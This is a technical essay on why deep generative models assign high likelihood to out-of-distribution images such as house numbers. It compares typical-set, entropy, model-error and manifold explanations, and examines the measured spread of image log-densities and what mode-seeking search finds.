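When Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that house numbers lie outside the typical set, they meant the model's typical set, so their suggestion comes close to restating what they had observed. A model can assign an image of a house number 10^994 times the likelihood of a photograph and still never generate one, provided that possible photographs outnumber possible house numbers by far more than 10^994 to one. A ratio of 10^994 amounts to only about 1.1 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values.

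Later researchers applied the idea to the true distribution of the photographs. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath call this the typical set hypothesis and argue against it in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

### No detector works against every alternative

They start by showing that a detector that judges one input at a time can fail even if it knows the exact density of normal data. Such a detector reduces each input x to a score φ(x) and rejects some range of scores. If different inputs can share a score, we can construct a distribution of anomalies that the detector can't tell apart from normal data. We draw a score from the distribution of scores for normal data, then pick an input with that score, favouring some candidates more than the distribution of normal data does. The resulting inputs are distributed differently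 from normal data, but their scores have exactly the same distribution. The detector therefore flags anomalies exactly as often as it flags normal data, so its AUROC is 0.5.

In one example, normal data follows a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the alternative distribution comes from moving every sample onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Each sample's log-density stays the same, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can detect the change.

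This supports the view that a designer has to specify which anomalies matter, but it doesn't show whether a correct density would fail to flag house numbers in particular.

### The argument from overlapping supports

The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. If house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, they must be in its support. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath draw two uncomfortable conclusions from this.

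No detector can perfectly separate two sources whose supports overlap, since some inputs could have come from either, but the unavoidable error can be negligible. For example, Gaussian static with half the usual contrast has the same support as ordinary static, yet a test that measures each picture's length as a vector would confuse the two less than once in 10^150 pictures.

Their other point is that a wrong model can detect anomalies better than a perfect one. If p is the density of the normal data and q that of the anomalies, a model with density proportional to p/q misrepresents the normal data but ranks inputs optimally. To show this, they needed data with a known density, so they treated a pretrained Glow model as the true distribution. They trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples and stopped early. The smaller model fitted new samples worse than the pretrained one, at 3.67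 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected celebrity faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Improving a model's fit therefore doesn't always improve detection. Li and colleagues found the same effect with real photographs.

They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the typical set contains sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. So small size and high probability can't be the reason to prefer the typical set. The only property they find unique to it is that its members are nearly equally probable, which has no obvious use in a detector. Supporters can answer that they wanted normal inputs to resemble samples, and the all-heads sequence does not.

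### How small an error is enough

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it more plausible that the supports do not overlap. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws. They admit that this assumption is untestable. If it holds, the true density of a house number is zero, and the high likelihood is an error in the model's estimate.

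A model that generates good photographs can still give anomalies higher likelihood than normal images, because this takes very little misplaced probability. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible anomalies with probability zero. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the normal images to the anomalies and spreads it evenly, each anomaly has a probability of 1 in a million and each normal image has 0.99 in a million. The model then ranks every anomaly above every normal image, but its average log-likelihood on normal data drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8256. With 100 anomalies, moving 0.01% is enough, and the log-likelihood becomes −13.8156.

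The same thing could happen with photographs if images of house numbers make up a small enough fraction of all possible images. There is some reason to think they do, since far more combinations of pixels give a textured pattern than a smooth one. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) calculates that all the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset fit into a set of simple images that takes up 10^−116 of the volume of all images of that size, and the digits themselves take up even less. A model that gave this set a total probability of only 1 in 10^50 would still give it an average density 10^66 times that of a uniform distribution over all images.

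The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained PixelCNN++ on pictures of clothing, first in the usual way and then with the added goal of lowering the likelihood of handwritten digits. The AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing pictures fell from −1,550 to −1,562, a loss of less than 1%. The same kind of network can therefore model clothing almost equally well without ranking digits above it, although ordinary training doesn't produce such a model. The result doesn't prove that the true density of a digit is zero.

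### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, had already asked why the misplaced likelihood falls on images like house numbers. They first proved that the training objective cannot prevent it. For any bounded density and any finite list of unfamiliar images, another density gives every training image the same likelihood as before and the unfamiliar images arbitrarily high likelihood. It can be constructed by moving probability from regions without training images into tiny balls around the unfamiliar ones. Which of these densities a model learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

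Many flows, including Glow, consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to calculate a shift t and a log-scale s for each of the others:

y = (x + t) · e^s

The log-likelihood rises with the sum of the s values but falls as the final latent vector gets longer. The layer can therefore raise the likelihood most when −t predicts x accurately, because x + t is then close to zero and a large s can stretch it without making y large.

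Since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, a layer can predict a pixel well by copying its neighbours, and this works for almost any picture with some structure. A flow trained only on clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well. Large patches of a single colour are easiest to predict, which helps explain why plain images get the highest likelihoods.

Kirichenko and colleagues then made copying harder by forcing the information used for each prediction through a narrow layer. With clothing as normal data, the flow now gave clothing higher likelihood than digits, and the likelihood of clothing hardly changed. With celebrity faces as normal data, the flow still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihood than faces.

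Replacing the pixels with features from a classifier worked better. They ran the images through a classifier trained on ImageNet and trained flows on the 1,792 features it produced. No unfamiliar dataset now had a higher average likelihood than the normal data. The AUROC was 0.73 with CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, and close to 1 when faces or house numbers were the normal data. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the original images, which is further evidence that high dimension isn't the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also got good results with features. A likelihood threshold had the highest AUROC of seven deep-learning detectors on nine of their ten datasets of image and text features.

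### The entropy of the unfamiliar data

In Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, the explanation starts from an exact formula for the average log-likelihood. Call the distribution of normal data P, the distribution of the anomalies Q, and the model's density m. For an anomaly x with true density q(x), we can write

log m(x) = log q(x) − log [q(x)/m(x)]

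Averaged over samples from Q, the first term on the right is minus the entropy of Q. The average of log [q(x)/m(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to the model. It measures how badly the model describes Q, and is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. So the average log-likelihood of the anomalies is −H(Q) − KL(Q, model). The same steps for normal data give −H(P) − KL(P, model), and subtracting one from the other gives

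normal average − anomaly average = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q, model) − KL(P, model)

A density threshold works on average if this is positive. The last term is zero for a perfect model, but the result can still be negative if the anomalies have low enough entropy.

For example, let normal data be sequences of tosses of the coin that lands heads three times in four, and let the anomalies come from a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. The model is exactly right about the first coin. In bits per toss:

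| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Entropy of normal data, H(P) | 0.811 |
| Entropy of anomalies, H(Q) | 0.286 |
| KL(Q, model) | 0.208 |
| KL(P, model) | 0 |
| Normal average minus anomaly average | −0.317 |

Over 100 tosses, an anomaly's log-likelihood is on average about 32 bits higher than a normal sequence's. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that a random anomaly has a higher likelihood than a random normal input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the difference between the average log-likelihoods and σ² is the sum of the two log-likelihoods' variances. Here the bound is 94%, and the actual probability is above 99.99%. Yet the model would produce a sequence with 95 or more heads only about once in 8.5 million tries.

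These anomalies are also outside the typical set of the first coin, so the entropy and typical-set explanations agree about this example, but they lead to different remedies. A typicality test compares an input's negative log-likelihood with the entropy of normal data and ignores the entropy of the anomalies. If a source repeats heads, heads, heads, tails forever, its entropy is zero and its KL divergence from the model is 0.811 bits per toss. The low entropy offsets the divergence, so the average log-likelihood is exactly normal and the test fails to detect the anomaly. In a likelihood ratio, H(Q) appears once for each model and cancels on average, which may be why ratio methods do well on house numbers.

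The formula holds whatever causes the high likelihoods, which limits how much it can explain. If the supports of the normal data and the anomalies don't overlap and the model fits the normal data perfectly, KL(Q, model) is infinite and the anomalies have zero likelihood, however low their entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that nobody observes this in practice and that poor model fit may be part of the reason.

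### Raising the entropy of test inputs

If low entropy causes the high likelihoods, adding noise to the anomalies should lower them. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tried this with Glow. They added Gaussian noise to house numbers only and left the CIFAR-10 photographs alone. The AUROC rose to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range. They also proved that, for noise of variance σ² in d dimensions, the normal average exceeds the anomaly average by at least

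(d/2) · ln(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P, model)

which grows with σ.

A working detector can't know which inputs are anomalies, so Kim and Yoon let the amount of noise depend on how familiar the input looks:

1. Train a flow on normal data.
2. Run the training images through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store the features.
3. For a test image, find the highest cosine similarity λ between its features and any of the stored ones.
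4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)·α to every pixel value, with α = 0.4.
5. Score the noisy image by its likelihood under the flow.

The table gives the AUROC with a flow called ResFlow. In the noise-only column, the test image was discarded after step 3 and the flow received only the noise, with α = 0.1.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Likelihood with added noise | Likelihood of noise alone | Similarity λ alone |
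|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gains are large, but the last two columns suggest that they come from the classifier. Similarity alone does at least as well, and the flow does just as well when it is not given the image. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that their method does not beat similarity alone on these pairs. To show that the flow can contribute, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated normal data from anomalies with an AUROC of only about 0.76. With house numbers as normal data, their method then scored between 0.78 and 0.82. But plain likelihood scores at least 0.995 on those same pairs,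 so in this test adding the random numbers made the results worse than using likelihood alone.

The experiment that adds noise to house numbers alone is better evidence that entropy affects likelihood, but it doesn't separate the effect of entropy from that of model error. Noise also makes house numbers less like anything in the training data, which should increase KL(Q, model), a term the bound leaves out. If the model had mistakenly put high density on a tiny region around house numbers, noise would also lower their likelihood by moving them out of that region.

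### Which observations separate the explanations

Several of the best-known facts fit every explanation, so they don't help choose between them. CIFAR-10 models never generate house numbers, even though they give them high likelihood. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that high density over a large region would mean a lot of probability, and the model would then generate such images. House numbers must therefore occupy very little volume, whether the density is correct or mistaken. The reversal also runs in only one direction, since models trained on house numbers don't give photographs a higher likelihood. Typicality tests work whatever makes a likelihood unusual, so their success doesn't support one explanation over another.

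Kamkari and colleagues think the problem isn't a mismatch between the model and real photographs, because their models gave their own generated images lower likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. But the model in the example with a million images does the same, since it generates normal images 99% of the time and each normal image has a lower probability than any anomaly. Kamkari and colleagues agree that the supports of photographs and house numbers probably don't overlap. They also describe the model as wrong only in a region of tiny volume, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call that a bad fit.

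If digits had high density among clothing pictures, models that fit the clothing about equally well should all give digits high likelihood, but some don't. A narrow layer or a second training goal reverses the ranking with little or no loss of fit. The likelihood threshold scored 0.88 on digits with ResFlow but 0.073 with the flow that Kamkari and colleagues used, though Kim and Yoon, who used ResFlow, had also enlarged the images. The results on house numbers are harder to explain by architecture. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, Kamkari and colleagues' flow scored 0.063 on house numbers, and their diffusion model, which has no coupling layers, scored 0.064. Either all these networks tend to give smooth images high likelihood, or the low entropy of house numbers matters more than the differences between the networks.

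Choi and colleagues found separate evidence that the models are inaccurate. Glow placed even CIFAR-10 photographs inside the Gaussian shell, where an exact model would not put them.

An image's density can also depend on the coordinates used to describe its colours. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The change in log-density ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, and this spread is wider than the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between photographs and house numbers. If house numbers are outside the support, their true density is zero in any coordinates, but if they are inside it, whether they lie in a dense region depends partly on how the file stores colour.

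On balance, model error is the best-supported explanation, and low entropy accounts well for which unfamiliar images get high likelihood as a result. The claim that house numbers have high density under the true distribution of photographs is the hardest to test, because it requires them to have some positive probability, and no dataset could show whether that probability is zero or 1 in 10^100.

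Even if the model is at fault, fitting normal data better may not improve detection. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and found that the flows that assigned higher likelihood to new faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. In the example with a million images, correcting the ranking would improve the average log-likelihood by only 0.01, which is easy to miss when comparing two models.

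## Whether real images and text concentrate as the theory assumes

A typical set is useful only if the log-densities of normal data cluster around their average. The asymptotic equipartition property guarantees this for long sequences of independent symbols, but neighbouring pixels and words depend on one another. Whether the log-densities of photographs and text also cluster has to be measured, since it is easy to construct a source whose log-densities do not.

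### Two shells with nothing between them

Suppose half the samples come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other half from one with standard deviation 4, both centred at zero in 1,000 dimensions. If the samples are pictures of static, half of them have four times the contrast of the rest. The two groups lie in shells at distances of about 31.6 and 126.5 from the centre. The samples in the outer shell are spread over 4^1,000 times as much volume, so their log-density is lower by 1,000 · ln 4, or about 1,386 nats.

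Surprise averages 1,420 nats in the inner shell and 2,806 in the outer one, with a standard deviation of only 22 nats within each. The entropy is the mean of these two averages, 2,113 nats, which is 31 standard deviations from either. Points with exactly that surprise lie about 49 from the centre, and fewer than one sample in 10^100 is that far from both shells.

A typical set with a margin of 500 nats therefore contains practically no samples. The margin has to be about 730 nats for the set to hold 95% of them, and the set then includes every point at a distance between 30 and 131 from the centre. That includes static with a standard deviation of 2, which this source never produces. The high-density region also includes this static, because the density falls steadily from the centre and the region is a ball of radius 130. This source is the continuous counterpart of Shannon's choice between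 two coins.

The mixture's proportions hardly affect the gap between the two log-densities. If only one sample in 100 came from the outer shell, the gap would grow by 4.6 nats. The log-densities would be equal only if the outer shell were 10^602 times as common as the inner one.

### Learning a normalised density

The same mixture is a test case in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025), the most detailed study of how photographs' log-densities are distributed. It shows why diffusion models don't directly give reliable densities. These models learn the score, which is the slope of the log-density. Adding up slopes along a path between the shells would give the difference in their log-densities, but there are no samples on the path to learn from. A network that learned only slopes, from 100,000 samples, was accurate on the shells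 but wrong about their relative log-densities, and its answer changed each time the training was repeated.

Their solution is to learn the densities of noisy images at every noise level, because with enough noise the shells merge. The network takes a noisy image y and the noise variance t, and outputs an estimate U(y, t) of the surprise. Training fits two derivatives of U, where x is the clean image and d the number of pixel values:

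slope of U as y changes = average of (y − x)/t

slope of U as t changes = average of d/(2t) − |y − x|²/(2t²)

Both averages run over the clean images that could have produced y. Fitting the first slope amounts to learning to remove noise, as in any diffusion model. The second slope links the noise levels. Together, the two slopes determine U up to a constant. The constant comes from the highest noise level, where the images are almost exactly Gaussian and their entropy is (d/2) · ln(2πet). On the two-shell mixture, the method recovered the true log-density.

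Guth and colleagues then trained the network on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. To check that the results did not depend on which images they used, they split the dataset in half and trained a separate model on images from each half. The two models gave very different log-densities to the same image when trained on 100 images each, but nearly agreed on every image when trained on 100,000 each. The images with the highest densities needed the most training data before the models agreed.

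### The spread of log-densities in ImageNet

The main measurements used greyscale versions of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, each with 4,096 pixel values. Density is given in decibels per dimension, where a difference of 10 is a factor of 10 in density for every pixel, or 10^4,096 for the whole image.

The average log-density was 11.4 dB per dimension, with a range of 34.4. The most probable photograph therefore had about 10^14,000 times the density of the least probable one. The highest-density photographs show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, while the lowest-density ones are full of dense texture. Changing a picture's brightness had little effect on its density, but raising its contrast lowered it. A blank mid-grey image scored about 47.5, higher than any of the photographs.

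The values closely follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the share of images with a log-density below v is

exp(−e^(−(v − 9.57)/3.17))

This distribution has a long tail towards high log-densities. It usually describes the largest of many independent quantities, whereas their sum would be Gaussian. Guth and colleagues don't know why it fits photographs. They found a similar skew in CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, though the fit was worse.

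The fitted distribution has a standard deviation of about 4.1 dB per dimension, or 3,800 nats across all 4,096 dimensions. For a Gaussian with that many dimensions, the standard deviation of the surprise is 45 nats, and for any log-concave distribution it is at most 64. If the estimates are even roughly right, the theorems that guarantee concentration for log-concave distributions do not apply to photographs.

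Guth and colleagues explain that low-density photographs still appear because images at lower densities must fill enough extra space to nearly cancel the difference in density. According to the Gumbel fit, for example, log-densities of 8 and 11.5 dB per dimension are about equally common. Their densities differ by a factor of about 10^1,400, so the images at the lower level must fill about 10^1,400 times as much space.

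The same trade-off gave a sharp peak at one number of heads for the biased coin, but photographs have no such peak because the two effects nearly balance over a huge range.

*Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) builds on this result and proposes that synthetic images for pretraining vision models should match the broad spread of log-densities found in real images, as well as their appearance.

### What the spread does to the two definitions

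We can use the Gumbel fit to calculate which photographs each definition would reject at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Rule | Log-densities it accepts, in dB per dimension | Photographs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Density threshold | Above 6.1 | The 5% with the lowest density, mostly dense textures |
| Typical set | 3.7 to 19.1 | The 4.8% with the highest density, mostly plain scenes, and the lowest 0.2% |

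The two rules disagree on 9.7% of ordinary photographs, close to the maximum possible 10% at this false-alarm rate, compared with 4.7% of samples of Gaussian static with 3,072 values each. The choice of definition therefore affects everyday photographs as well as unusual images such as a blank grey square.

The entropy also no longer measures how many normal images there are. Guth and colleagues use it to estimate that there are about 10^5,180 natural images, out of 10^9,860 possible pictures of this size with 256 shades of grey. That conversion works if nearly all natural images are about equally probable. With the Gumbel spread, even the smallest set that holds 95% of photographs has more than 10^2,000 times as many images as the estimate, because it has to include textured images with far lower densities.

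A detector can avoid assuming concentration by learning which log-densities are common, as DoSE does. On the two-shell mixture, the learned distribution would have two peaks, and the detector would reject log-densities in the gap between them. On ImageNet, the distribution would have one broad peak, so log-density alone would still be weak evidence of whether a photograph is normal.

### How far to trust the measurements

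Guth and colleagues can't prove that their training method estimates the true density well. Two models trained on separate photographs can share the same bias, such as one towards smooth images. The estimates may be unreliable outside the region where the data lie, and the estimated density may not integrate to exactly 1.

The two models agreed to within about 0.1 dB per dimension, but even that small difference is a factor of 10^41 in an image's density. With errors that large, we can't use such a model to work out how common one kind of photograph is compared with another. But the error is tiny next to the spread of 34.4 dB per dimension. Differences in image preparation and calculation method can shift published likelihoods by about 0.5 bits (1.5 dB) per dimension, which is also much too small to explain the spread.

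A shared bias is harder to rule out. It would matter to anyone who wants to know the true distribution of photographs, but less to someone building a detector, who has to work with a model's densities anyway.

Guth and colleagues also tried to raise the density of ten pictures by gradient ascent, making 1,000 small changes to the pixels in the direction that raised the log-density fastest. This generally made the pictures smoother and added some visual artefacts. The picture that gained the most went from 12.4 to 20.6 dB per dimension, which about 3% of photographs reach or exceed according to the Gumbel fit. Pictures that started above 20 did not improve, partly because the calculation became unstable there, so no picture came close to the blank image's 47.5.

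### A second peak from black-and-white photographs

A follow-up study by Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (May 2026), repeated the measurement with a larger network and colour images. A Gumbel distribution again fitted most of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, but black-and-white photographs produced a second peak near 38 dB per dimension. When the model filled in missing parts of pictures, smoother results again tended to have higher densities.

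ImageNet is thus a mixed source, made up mostly of colour photographs. Its black-and-white photographs belong to it just as much, but a typical set around the average would reject them.

Black-and-white photographs stored in colour have high density because their red, green and blue values are equal at every pixel. A colour image with 4,096 pixels has 12,288 values, but a black-and-white one can vary in only 4,096 directions. A model can therefore concentrate the probability of all such photographs in a very thin layer.

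### Data on a surface

Many researchers accept the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If this is exactly true, the surface has no volume in the full space, so the data distribution has no density in that space, and neither a high-density region nor a typical set is defined.

A model can still be trained on such data, but its likelihood has no upper limit. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*. The data equal −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, and the model is a mixture of two narrow Gaussians, one centred at each point. Narrowing the Gaussians raises the density at both points without limit, whatever their weights. If the model gives weight 0.8 to −1 and 0.2 to 1, its average log-likelihood is 0.58 nats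 lower than with the correct weights. Halving the width of both Gaussians adds 0.69 nats, which more than offsets that loss.

They prove that the same can happen on any sufficiently smooth surface. For every smooth distribution on the surface, whether or not it matches the data, some sequence of models approaches that distribution while the density goes to infinity all over the surface. A model can therefore reach high likelihood by finding the surface, even if it has not learned how the data are distributed along it. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that this affects variational autoencoders, normalising flows and other models trained by likelihood, because the surface is "infinitely thin".

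If a model spreads the data over a layer of thickness σ around a k-dimensional surface in D-dimensional space, the log-density includes the term (D − k) · ln(1/σ). For CIFAR-10, using the earlier estimate of 11 dimensions out of 3,072, halving the thickness adds about 2,100 nats to every image's log-density. A typical set can still work if k is the same everywhere, because all the log-densities shift by the same amount. But if two images lie on parts of the data whose dimensions differ by 1,000, halving the thickness moves their log-densities another 693 nats apart. Varying dimension could therefore produce a broad spread of log-densities like the one in ImageNet.

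Digital photographs have finitely many possible values, so strictly they have probabilities rather than infinite densities. Adding a little noise also gives them a proper density. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reply that this density is still extremely peaked, and in their experiments added noise did not prevent the problem. They recommend first compressing the data to fewer dimensions and learning the density there. The resulting densities are finite but depend on the compression, so the designer's choice of coordinates matters again.

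### Combining likelihood with local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues use dimension to detect anomalies, since a region that is thin in enough directions can have high density but almost no probability. In their three-dimensional example, the model represents normal data as a flat sheet and anomalies as a thin thread. Suppose the sheet is one unit wide and both have a thickness of 10^−7. Even if the model generates a point on the thread only once in a million tries, the density at the thread's centre is still ten times that of the sheet.

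Their test therefore needs the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's data vary near a given image. For a flow, they count the independent directions in which a small change to the latent vector noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and calculate the score each time. The scores point back towards the surface, so the number of independent directions among them is the number of dimensions the surface lacks. The test then has two thresholds:

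1. If the log-likelihood is low, flag the image.
2. If the log-likelihood is high but the local dimension is low, flag it too.
3. Accept the image if both are high.

The table gives the AUROC for likelihood alone and for the combined test:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Flow, likelihood | Flow, combined | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
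| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The combined test doesn't need a second generative model or a compressor. Subtracting the compressed length, as Serrà and colleagues do, scored 0.835 on house numbers with the same flow, but reduced the score in the last row from 0.987 to 0.771.

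The comparison somewhat favors the combined test, though. A test with two thresholds has many possible settings for each false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues used the best one each time, which a user with no examples of anomalies could not identify. Because one setting ignores dimension altogether, the combined score can't fall below the score for likelihood alone. Kamkari and colleagues also found that their dimension estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of older methods, and suggest that the test works because only the ranking of the estimates has to be right.

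### Dimension changes with the image and the scale

Guth and colleagues measured dimension from the error that remains after denoising. If the images near x form a flat surface with k dimensions, the best possible denoiser removes noise perpendicular to the surface but not noise along it. With noise of variance t, the remaining squared error is about k · t, so dividing the error by t gives the dimension.

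The results don't fit a single low-dimensional surface. At many noise levels, the measured dimensions ranged from near 0 to nearly 4,096, depending on the image. Plain photographs with high density had few dimensions even at small scales, while textured ones had nearly all 4,096 even at fairly large scales. An image's dimension could also change with scale. Below a noise variance of about 10^−5, the rounding of pixel values limits the measurement.

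These findings complicate the combined test of Kamkari and colleagues, which treats high likelihood together with low dimension as a sign that a region holds little probability. High density and low dimension also occur together in ordinary ImageNet photographs, and Guth and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhoods of plain and textured images hold similar amounts of probability. The combined test may therefore flag a photograph of a small object on a white background, much as a typicality test does.

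### Equipartition for language models

Text has discrete probabilities, so the manifold objection does not apply. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a form of equipartition for text that a language model generates. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step n it has a probability distribution pₙ for the next token. The theorem compares two averages over a text of N tokens y₁, …, y_N:

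surprise per token = −(1/N) · [log₂ p₁(y₁) + … + log₂ p_N(y_N)]

entropy per token = (1/N) · [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)]

The first average is the logarithm of the perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. As the text gets longer, the difference between the two averages converges to zero.

The proof does not need independent tokens. At each step, the token's expected surprise equals the entropy of the distribution it comes from, whatever came before. The differences between surprise and entropy therefore average zero and are uncorrelated. If each difference has a variance of at most G², their average over N tokens has a variance of at most G²/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average is more than ε from zero is then at most G²/(Nε²).

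However, the entropy per token depends on the text and need not settle at any particular value. Shannon's example of choosing between a fair and a biased coin satisfies the theorem, because the surprise and the entropy both approach the value for the chosen coin. Yet long sequences don't cluster around one average, since the two coins have different values. The theorem therefore supports comparing each text with its own entropy, but not comparing every text with the same number.

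It also covers only text sampled from the model itself. Mudireddy and colleagues tested several kinds of text on GPT-2 (2019) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024). In their examples of the models' own text, the surprise stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy, even when the text was repetitive or ungrammatical. For Llama, the surprise of a magazine article and a text by ChatGPT was several standard deviations above the entropy. The surprise of excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* was several standard deviations below it, because Llama had memorised them.

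These are only a few texts, and the method calculated entropy from only the 100 or so most likely tokens at each step. This usually makes the entropy too low, so the method probably exaggerated how surprising the first two texts were. Still, good human writing can fail this test in either direction, and bad writing by the model passes it.

Some evidence suggests that text written by people shows ordinary concentration within a single collection. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to estimate the entropy per token of individual texts. As the texts got longer, the estimates varied less and approached the value that the paper's theory predicts for the collection. Mixing two collections with different values would again give more than one cluster.

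A text's length also affects its average surprise per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that, in many sources, characters keep getting easier to predict as the preceding text grows to about 10,000 characters. A long text can therefore have a lower average than a short one of the same kind, so a typicality test should compare texts of similar length.

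## What a search for the most probable input finds

Engineers use density models to produce outputs as well as to score inputs. They can draw a sample from the model or search for the output with the highest score, as a translation program does when it looks for the most probable German version of an English sentence. When outputs have many dimensions, the two methods can give very different results.

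### Why a search leaves the samples behind

Volume affects which inputs a sampler produces, but not where a search ends, because a search compares only densities. Suppose a program starts from any sequence of tosses of the coin that lands heads three times in four, and changes one toss at a time whenever this raises the sequence's probability. Each change from tails to heads triples the probability, so the program always ends at all heads. With 100 tosses, a sampler would produce that sequence about once in 3 trillion tries.

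Sampling at a reduced temperature T is between ordinary sampling and a search for the mode. It draws outcomes in proportion to p^(1/T), so T = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and samples approach the mode as T approaches 0. For the coin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of heads from 75% to 90%. For a Gaussian, the temperature multiplies the variance, so the shell's radius shrinks from √d to √(T·d). In 3,072 dimensions, a temperature of 0.9 gives static with only 5% less contrast, but about 98% of the pictures fall outside the 95% typical set.

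A weak search, such as picking the densest of many random samples, stays closer to the samples. The densest of a million random pictures of static has a log-density about 180 nats above the average, which is 12% of the way to that of the blank grey square. A search that follows the gradient goes much further. Guth and colleagues, for example, raised the density of photographs this way and made them smoother.

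### Cartoons from models trained on photographs

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered diffusion models towards high density to see what was there. Their method changes only the last part of the usual process of removing noise:

1. Choose a threshold noise level.
2. Generate an image in the usual way until its noise has fallen to the threshold.
3. From there, follow this equation until no noise is left:

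dy = [f·y − g²·∇log p(y)] ds

Here y is the image, s is time (which runs backwards during generation), and p is the density of images at the current noise level. The numbers f and g describe how training added the noise. The usual random sampler follows the same equation but adds fresh noise at every step. Like the random momentum in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, this noise keeps the image from simply following the gradient to the densest point.

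If the data are Gaussian, step 3 ends almost exactly at the most probable clean image given the noisy one. For other data, it is an approximation. The exact calculation would take at least 6,000 times as much computation per step, even for CIFAR-10's small images. The approximation still found images with very high probability density. At every noise level that Karczewski and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the result was more probable than all 512 ordinary samples generated from the same noisy image.

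The table gives average likelihoods in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Negative values are possible because a density can exceed 1.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density images, lower threshold | High-density images, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4.44 | 2.65 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.10 | −2.74 |
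| Faces, 256 by 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 | −2.58 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 | −0.66 |

The largest gap for faces is about 5 bits per value, and each image has 196,608 values, so the high-density images have about 10^297,000 times the density of ordinary samples.

The images were blank when the threshold was high, looked like cartoon drawings when it was moderate, and were blurry when it was low. The training data contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images in a compressed latent space, also produced cartoon-like or blurry images, even though every prompt asked for a photo.

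A density threshold would accept all these images. Their surprise averages 4 to 12 standard deviations below that of ordinary samples from the same model, so a typical set would reject nearly all of them, even though the log-densities of images vary widely.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 photographs of faces by six different amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across the original and blurred photographs, log-density had a 97% correlation with how little information each picture contained, measured by the size of its compressed PNG file. Including heavily blurred pictures probably makes this correlation higher than it would be among ordinary photographs. The proposed explanation is that smooth pictures, like black-and-white ones, have a low intrinsic dimension.

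### Using density to control detail

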